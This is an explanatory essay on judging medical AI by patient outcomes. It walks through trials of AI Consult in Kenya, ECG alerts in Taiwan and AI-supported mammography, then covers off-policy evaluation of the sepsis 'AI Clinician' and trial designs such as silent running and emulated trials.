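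The published reductions imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without AI. Yet more than 95 percent of the patients who answered the phone felt better. So most of these errors either did no harm that patients would notice within a week or were not really errors. Even a tool that prevented every error could have made only a few more patients feel better by the time of the call.

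Whether patients looked for care elsewhere was not a reliable guide to the quality of their care either. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9 percent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 percent). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed.

### The randomized trial

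Four days after the first study ended, a larger team began a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no role in the research.

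Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which of the reported problems were treatment failures. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

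The same physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits and preferred those written with AI. For treatment plans, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.71 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.25 to 2.34). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. For example, if 70 percent of the plans made without AI earned a good rating, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 80 percent of those made with AI did.

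Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 percent) than in the other group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08), but that difference could be due to chance.

### How the two figures can point in opposite directions

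The researchers randomized clinical officers, not patients, and some officers saw many more patients than others. This left the two groups unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic treated 90 in the AI group and 585 in the other.

Suppose there are only two clinics, and treatment fails twice as often at Clinic A, perhaps because its patients are sicker. AI prevents a fifth of the failures at both:

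| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because three quarters of its patients went to Clinic A. An adjusted analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their own data, but the uneven numbers make the same problem a likely reason.

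News reports give different figures. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gives 2.2 and 2.0 percent, while NPR describes a 23 percent decrease in failures. Both report that the difference was not statistically significant.

The adjusted figure is the better guide to AI's effect because it accounts for differences between clinics. But it is based on only 196 failures among 16 clinics and 103 officers. The estimates favored AI at 14 of the clinics, though these are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average for all of them.

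### Why better ratings did not bring a clear benefit

One possible reason is that clinicians often did not fully follow the AI's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. In the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 percent before this campaign and 13 percent after it began. The trial added no new incentives, so a clinic that did more to encourage clinicians to follow the advice might see a larger effect.

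The control group may also have learned from AI. Penda had offered an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, and some officers in the control group may have used the newer version during the first study. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that co-workers without the tool had started writing better notes too.

Both of these could have made the tool look less useful than it is. But they don't explain why the ratings improved while the outcomes did not clearly improve, because both measures come from the same clinicians, who followed the same share of the advice.

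A better explanation for the gap is that most of the patients would have recovered anyway. About 60 percent had a fever or an infection, and treatment succeeded for 98 percent of the control group. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out that much of primary care deals with conditions that resolve on their own, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

The short follow-up would also have missed some benefits. If Njeri had sent the baby home with a cold, he would probably have got over it within two weeks, and nobody would have recorded a failure. Nobody would have recorded one for a patient with untreated high blood pressure either, since a stroke might come years later.

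The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, and the panel rated what they had written. When the researchers checked specific decisions, they found that clinicians in the two groups were about equally likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for a fever, diagnose high blood pressure, or refer a malnourished child to a nutritionist. These comparisons were small (only 315 patients counted toward the one on antibiotics), so they could easily have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents a patient, nearly four times the cost of running the AI, so the tool probably changed more than the wording of the notes.

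The Nigerian study of language-model advice also suggests that notes can improve more than care does, since physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no benefit.

Finally, AI Consult may have helped patients even though the trial couldn't show it. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a best estimate of five fewer. This rules out a very large benefit, but preventing five failures per 1,000 would be well worth 4 cents a patient. Detecting a modest effect would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

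The trial therefore shows that a fairly large improvement in ratings can come with a change in patients' health too small to detect among 9,000 people, but not that better ratings are useless.

### Ratings and agreement rates

In both studies, experts rated the quality of care, but nobody calculated how often the AI and the clinicians made the same decision. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about agreement rates, but they don't support using them to predict patient benefit. A good rating at least shows that an expert read the case and approved of the decision, which a match with a clinician's decision doesn't show. If it is uncertain whether better-rated decisions make patients healthier, a company can't assume that a high agreement rate means patients will benefit.

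An agreement rate would also have been a poor way to judge this tool, which is useful only when it disagrees with the clinician. At the start of the 2025 study, the AI's first check gave a red alert in about 45 percent of visits. Each of these alerts would count against the AI if it were judged by how often it agreed with the clinical officers. Yet physicians found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits where the AI's final verdict on the diagnosis was red, compared with 21 percent where it was green.

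### Two heart alerts in Taiwan

Other kinds of medical AI have had clearer effects on patients. In 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol and colleagues reviewed all 88 published randomized trials of medical AI. Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024) that most of them measured an intermediate outcome, such as whether doctors found a polyp, and that none had deaths as its main outcome.

A week later, Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) published one that did, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. They had trained an AI to predict how likely a patient was to die from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients at two Taiwanese hospitals to usual care or to an alert group, whose physicians received the AI's report and a warning if the risk was high.

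Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the alert group and 4.3 percent of the control group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, which only just excludes 1 (no effect). Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), who received more intensive care in the alert group than in the control group.

The drop in heart disease deaths among high-risk patients looks suspiciously large. In the alert group, 0.2 percent died of heart disease, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. Few treatments prevent nine in ten deaths, and there were probably only about 20 such deaths in total, so chance may have exaggerated the effect. Lin, Liu and colleagues say it isn't fully clear how the alert reduced deaths, and many of them could profit from sales of the AI outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical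 Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, includes no other randomized trial with a reduction in deaths as its main result.

Some of the same researchers also trained an AI to recognize a different problem, hearts that pump weakly, using ECGs paired with ultrasound measurements (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*). They tested it on 13,631 hospital patients. Doctors newly diagnosed a weak heart in 1.5 percent of patients with the AI and 1.1 percent without it, and did not order more ultrasound scans. But 30-day death rates were almost the same, at 4.3 and 4.5 percent (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17).

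The second AI did what its makers trained it to do, and it may still help patients later. Doctors usually prescribe drugs when they discover a weak heart, and the drugs may take more than a month to affect death rates. By contrast, a doctor who learns that a patient is likely to die soon can move him to intensive care that day.

### More cancers found, more polyps found

Screening programs have a similar problem, because finding more disease helps only if that disease would have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,915 women. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas.

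The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers found between a clear screening and the next appointment, either because the screening missed them or because they grew quickly afterwards. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse.

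ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers as a finding, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the result does not show that AI prevents these cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that the screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Together with the interval cancer rates, these percentages imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it. Interval cancers fell by only about 11, from 93 to 82. So radiologists using AI found about seven extra cancers at screening for every interval cancer that AI might have prevented. Finding the others also raises sensitivity, whether or not it helps the women. Some would probably have shown up at a later screening, when they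 might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused trouble, and finding those exposes women to treatment they don't need.

Interval cancers are therefore a more useful measure than cancers found at screening, but they are a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. In November 2026, England began a much larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

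The same question applies to software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy, since many polyps never cause harm. The others usually take many years to turn into cancer, so researchers who want a quick result count polyps instead of cancers. Removing more polyps should prevent some cancers, but doctors already see most of the large ones, so the extra polyps found with software are likely to be small and less dangerous.

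Suppose 1,000 people have 300 polyps in total, ten of which would become cancer. Doctors working alone find 200 polyps, including nine of those ten. If AI helps them find 50 more small polyps, they find 25 percent more polyps but can prevent at most one more cancer. Researchers would have to follow a very large number of people for years to find out whether the AI prevents any additional cancers.

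### Does the training target explain the results?

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train medical AI on treatment outcomes, and these trials could support their view. The AI trained on data about deaths reduced mortality, while GPT-4o, which learned mostly from text, improved what clinicians wrote.

| AI | What it looks for | Other improvement | Effect on patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
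| AI Consult | Errors in clinical notes | Better-rated diagnoses and plans | Treatment failures: 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| First ECG alert | Risk of death | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Deaths in 90 days: 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Second ECG alert | Weak heart | More new diagnoses | Deaths in 30 days: 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17) |
| MASAI software | Signs of breast cancer | More cancers found at screening | Interval cancers: 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

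The last column uses slightly different kinds of ratio, but a value below 1 always means fewer bad outcomes with AI. Only the first ECG alert had a statistically significant effect. However, the four intervals overlap, and a reduction of 10 to 15 percent would fit all of them. The results may therefore differ mainly because of chance and trial size, rather than because of the training target.

The two ECG alerts are the most useful pair to compare, because many of the same researchers tested them in similar patients, but the difference between their hazard ratios could be due to chance. The trials also differed in length of follow-up and in what a doctor could do after a warning.

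Whether patients benefit may depend more on what doctors can do than on what the AI learned. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) reports that in another Taiwanese trial, an AI cut the time to treatment from 96 to 82 minutes, though it recognizes heart attacks on ECGs rather than predicting deaths. In breast screening, Jeff Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that women who had an MRI scan after an AI flagged them as high-risk despite a clear mammogram had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure" seen without MRI. This comparison measured the benefit of the scan rather than the benefit of using AI to choose the women.

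The first ECG alert also doesn't fully meet Kaul and Khurshid's request, because it predicts who will die rather than which treatment would save them. In the control group, patients with high-risk ECGs were also more likely to die of cancer and sepsis, and a warning about the heart can do little for someone dying of cancer. The physicians still had to work out whom they could help and how.

A direct test would change only the training target. Researchers could train two alerts on the same ECGs, one to predict which patients die and the other to predict which patients doctors move to intensive care. They could then randomly assign patients to an alert, with both alerts flagging the same share of patients and giving physicians the same warning. If fewer patients died with the first alert, the training target would be the most likely reason.

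## Can patient outcomes be measured well enough?

Someone who thinks patient outcomes matter most can still doubt that researchers can measure them well enough to judge an AI. Serious failures are rare in most clinics, so a trial needs many patients, and the developer may replace the AI before the trial ends. Old records are quicker to study, but they come from patients whose treatment the clinicians chose.

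### How many patients?

Suppose treatment fails for 2 percent of a clinic's patients, and an AI would cut this to 1.5 percent. With 1,000 patients in each group, researchers would expect 20 failures without the AI and 15 with it, a gap that chance often produces. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent if the AI makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, which is its chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Here n is about 10,800, or 21,600 patients in all.

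A trial needs more patients if researchers randomize clinicians instead of patients. They often randomize clinicians because a clinician who learns from the AI's advice may also use it on patients in the control group. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information than a patient of a different clinician. For their trial of AI Consult in Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues assumed that this would require 1.5 times as many patients.

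| Improvement to detect | Patients per group | If clinicians are randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures fall from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| Hospital admissions and deaths fall from 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 82,000 |

Only 31 of the 9,347 Kenyan patients in the main analysis died or went to hospital. By one estimate, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events, and the organizers decided not to extend the trial to look for them.

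Recruiting more patients isn't always enough. The factor of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per clinician, and it grows as each clinician sees more patients. If the results of the same clinician's patients are as closely related as the factor implies, a trial with 100 clinicians could never reliably detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, however long it ran. With 90 patients per clinician, a trial would need about 360 clinicians.

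Trials this large are possible. The Kenyan team enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in about 12 weeks, so at the same pace it could have enrolled 32,400 in under ten months. Researchers can also run smaller trials by studying patients at higher risk. If an AI prevents a quarter of failures, they need 10,800 patients per group when 2 percent of treatments fail, but about 2,000 when 10 percent fail. The objection is much stronger for rare diseases and for harms that take years to appear.

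### A model that changes before the trial ends

The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o and enrolled its last patient in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, and the journal accepted the trial paper the following June. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their results a "temporal benchmark". Results from a five-year trial that counted strokes would be far more out of date by publication.

An older model's trial result is still useful if researchers can connect it to the new model. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing a changed system with the version it would replace, on cases not used to develop it. If both versions give the same advice in 98 percent of cases, the trial's result should apply to most patients, and experts can review the other 2 percent. An agreement rate is more informative here than in a comparison with clinicians, because researchers already know how patients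 fared with the older version. But a new model meant to be much better will probably give different advice more often, and may need its own trial.

### Weighting old records

Researchers can use hospital records instead of recruiting patients, but a record shows only the result of the treatment the patient received. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how patients would have fared under different decisions. A common method, importance weighting, uses patients whose treatment matched the AI's choice to represent the rest.

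Suppose doctors gave drug A to 800 of 1,000 similar patients and drug B to the other 200, of whom 150 recovered. The AI would have given all 1,000 patients drug B, so each of the 200 who received it counts as five. The estimated recovery rate under the AI is 5 × 150 / 1,000, or 75 percent. The calculation does not use the outcomes of the 800 patients on drug A. The estimate is right only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' recovery.

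For treatment with several steps, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the formula

V = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Πₜ [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)]

V is the estimated average result under the AI, N is the number of patients, and Rₙ is the result for patient n, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. To calculate the patient's weight, wₙ, researchers start with the treatment given (aₜ) at each step t. They divide the probability that the AI would have chosen it for a patient in that condition (sₜ) by the probability that doctors would have chosen it, then multiply the ratios from all the steps. If the AI always makes one definite choice, a single treatment that differs from that choice reduces the patient's weight to zero.

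The number of patients whose treatment matches the AI's whole plan falls quickly as the plan gets longer. If doctors have a 70 percent chance of agreeing with the AI at each of ten steps, independently of the other steps, only about 2.8 percent of patients (0.7¹⁰) would match at every step. Out of 10,000 patients, about 280 would remain in the analysis, each weighted to represent about 35 patients. With 90 percent agreement at each step, about 35 percent would remain.

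So researchers who use outcome data from records still depend on agreement between the AI and doctors. The method becomes less useful the more the AI's treatments differ from the doctors'. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate policies close to current practice. They also suggest letting the AI offer several acceptable treatments, because more patients will then have received one that it recommends. Both suggestions are sensible, but they restrict the search to improvements that some doctors already make.

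### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn how to treat patients from the outcomes in their records concerns sepsis, in which an infection causes life-threatening organ damage. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which series of actions brings the highest reward. The program was rewarded when a patient survived and penalized when a patient died.

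The team trained the AI Clinician on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on the records of 79,000 more, without anyone treating a patient on its advice. For each four-hour period, it chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The researchers used importance weighting to estimate that its choices were reliably better than the doctors', and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its advice. In Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton reported that the AI's decision matched or beat the doctors' 98 percent of the time.

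Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had described serious problems with both kinds of evidence five months earlier. They trained a similar AI on sepsis records and set aside 3,855 patients for testing. On average, only 25 of these had received the AI's recommended treatment throughout. Those patients also had unusually short records, covering fewer than four periods on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

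One of the weighting methods ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. The estimate for that policy could include only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less sick to begin with.

The lower death rate among patients with matching doses was no more reliable. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses, deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. But they saw the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most of the doses the AI could recommend were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a patient whose dose was far from the recommendation was usually very sick and on a high dose. A similar flaw affected the Qingdao comparison of survival between patients whose treatment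 matched Watson's advice and those whose treatment did not.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the published system. They found that giving no drugs often scored better than the doctors' treatment, and suspected that the AI's score, like the score for giving no drugs, came from healthier patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflected the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI couldn't have the same bias because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

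The reply shows that the critics had not reproduced the AI Clinician and that its advice was not simply to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the weighted estimate was accurate. The developers pointed out that their model of patients predicted a death rate of 22.47 percent, close to the actual 22.5 percent, but this tested the model on the doctors' decisions, not on the AI's. They also said that in about two thirds of the patient conditions the AI distinguished, doctors had chosen its preferred treatment more than 5 percent of the time. That is a reasonable safeguard against bizarre advice, but if doctors matched the AI 5 percent of the time at each of three steps, only one patient in 8,000 would have been treated as it advised at all three.

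The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), they later assessed it against four hazards in sepsis treatment. A later study planned to run it in real time at two London hospital trusts. The developers had trained the AI on survival, but this study would use doctors' opinions to evaluate it. According to MedPath, which reproduces the study's registration, doctors would say whether the AI's dose looked appropriate and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 planned participants and an unknown status, with no update since February 2023.

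### The same problems in 2026

*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, says live testing of these systems is rarely feasible because of the risk to patients. It also finds that researchers evaluate them inconsistently.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing a false result can look. Rhee, who works for the Korean company JLK, used records of 44,894 stroke patients to train AIs to choose drugs that prevent blood clots. Each patient's record included only two decisions, one early in the hospital stay and one at discharge. Even so, importance weighting would have left the equivalent of about 94 patients, partly because doctors chose some of the six options very rarely.

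Rhee instead trained a second model to predict how patients would fare under the AI's decisions. This method uses every patient, but it depends on the model being right. The AI seemed slightly better than the doctors, and in one version of the analysis the result looked highly significant (p = 0.0002). But the reward was based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee removed the part of the result that patients' initial condition could predict, the apparent gain fell by about three quarters and could easily have been due to chance. Rhee estimated that the adjustment could also have hidden up to about a quarter of any real benefit, which is too little to explain the fall.

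Some newer work makes more modest claims. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also examines whether sepsis patients do better when doctors' decisions are closer to an AI's, but it presents the results as associations, not as proof that the AI's policy is best. Researchers are now applying similar methods to language models, as in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026).

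Collecting data on an AI in use doesn't remove confounding either. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of the sepsis alert TREWS covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The review presents this as evidence that the alert can help patients. But clinicians decided which alerts to act on, and they may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to save. Randomly withholding some alerts, as the Taiwanese ECG trial did, would allow a fairer comparison.

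### Which outcome?

Jeter and colleagues thought the AI Clinician should give more weight to keeping blood pressure up. Its developers replied that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. They chose 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients".

Survival is a better target than blood pressure, but it isn't the only thing that matters to patients. A treatment can prolong life but leave someone unable to wash or dress. Another can relieve symptoms slightly but require weekly hospital visits, or cost more than the patient can pay. Khan and colleagues warn that physicians may favor a clinical benefit despite a risk of psychological harm, while some patients care more about being able to do everyday tasks than about other health risks.

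An AI trained on outcomes needs a number for each result, so its developers have to make these judgments even if they never discuss them. Rhee gives a typical reward for stroke treatment. It uses a disability scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with an extra penalty for death and a small bonus for a very good recovery:

| Result after three months | Reward |
|---|---|
| No symptoms | 0.10 |
| Severe disability, needing constant care | −0.83 |
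| Death | −1.30 |

Under this reward, a full recovery instead of severe disability is worth 0.93, and survival with severe disability instead of death is worth 0.47. The AI would therefore treat one such recovery as about equal to two such lives saved. Some patients would agree, and others would find this appalling. More data can show how often each outcome follows a treatment, but not how much each should count.

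Trials also involve such choices. In the Kenyan trial, a return visit for unresolved symptoms and a death each counted as one treatment failure. Combining them made failures common enough to study, but an AI could reduce the total without preventing any deaths. Researchers can make the choice openly by asking patients to help pick the main outcome before the trial, and by also reporting deaths, symptoms and costs separately.

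### Workable designs

A hospital can begin by running the AI silently, so that it receives live patient data and records its advice, but nobody treating the patients sees that advice. The advice can't anchor the clinicians, so the hospital gets a fair agreement rate and a set of disagreements for experts to review. Silent running also reveals practical faults. The AI Clinician's developers acknowledged that it had used some laboratory results before doctors would have had them, an advantage it would lose in live use. Silent running can also test predictions, such as which patients will die. It can't show whether the AI's treatment would have worked better, because the patients receive the clinicians' treatment.

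A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether patients do no worse with the AI, within a margin that researchers set in advance. It suits a company that claims only that its AI equals clinicians, but it doesn't necessarily need fewer patients. If treatment fails for 2 percent of patients in both groups, ruling out an increase of half a percentage point takes about 12,300 patients per group. A margin of one point would reduce this to about 3,100, but an AI that causes nearly 50 percent more failures could then pass the trial. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for a clinical justification of the margin in such comparisons.

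Researchers can shrink a trial far more by randomizing only the patients for whom the AI and the clinician disagree. Suppose they disagree on a tenth of patients, and in those cases treatment fails 10 percent of the time with the clinician's choice and 5 percent with the AI's. If failures among the other patients bring the overall rate to 2 percent, the AI would reduce it to 1.5 percent, as in the earlier example. But the trial would need only about 430 patients per group, and researchers could find all 860 by screening about 8,600. Such a trial can be useful even when the AI and clinicians nearly always agree, because it leaves out the patients who would get the same treatment either way, and including them would dilute the difference.

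In such a trial, the clinician has to commit to a plan before seeing the AI's, and both plans have to be acceptable to offer a patient. If clinicians veto the AI's most unusual suggestions, the trial can't show whether those suggestions would have helped or harmed patients. The trial also measures the effect of following the AI's plan, but in ordinary use a busy clinician might ignore it.

A *staged rollout* can measure patient outcomes in ordinary use. A network of 12 clinics could introduce the AI at three clinics each month, in random order. Each month, researchers would compare the clinics that have the AI with those still waiting for it, so a flu season would affect both groups. Every clinic eventually gets the AI, which may make the study easier to accept. But 12 clinics is a small sample, and the result is hard to interpret if the developer changes the model halfway through.

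When a trial isn't possible, researchers can *emulate* one from patient records. Kaul and Khurshid recommend this approach for building new tests of medical AI. The researchers first describe the trial they would have run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start and which outcomes it would count. Then they search the records for patients who fit. For bladder infections, they could take women who had used trimethoprim in the past three months, compare those who received it again with those who received nitrofurantoin, and count how many in each group needed another antibiotic within two weeks.

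This would work much better than following a ten-step sepsis plan, because there is only one decision and doctors often choose each of the two drugs. Unrecorded differences between the women could still bias the result. Researchers can check their method by first applying it to a question that a randomized trial has already answered. Even a good emulation compares only the drugs, so it can show that the AI's preferred drug is better for such patients, but not that clinics using the AI have healthier patients.

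### When agreement might be enough

Agreement with clinicians could reasonably be the main evidence used to validate an AI for a narrow, low-risk decision if good trials support the treatment in similar patients and the clinicians decided independently, with at least as much information as the AI. Experts should still check some cases, and someone has to be able to notice harm and switch the AI off.

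Near-perfect agreement also limits how much harm the AI can do compared with clinicians, because a patient's outcome can change only when the two disagree. For allergy tablets, where a wrong refusal usually means a few days of sneezing, near-perfect agreement may be enough evidence for a regulator. For blood thinners, disagreement on 1 percent of a million renewals would affect 10,000 patients, any of whom could have a stroke or serious bleeding, so the regulator should also find out what happens to them.
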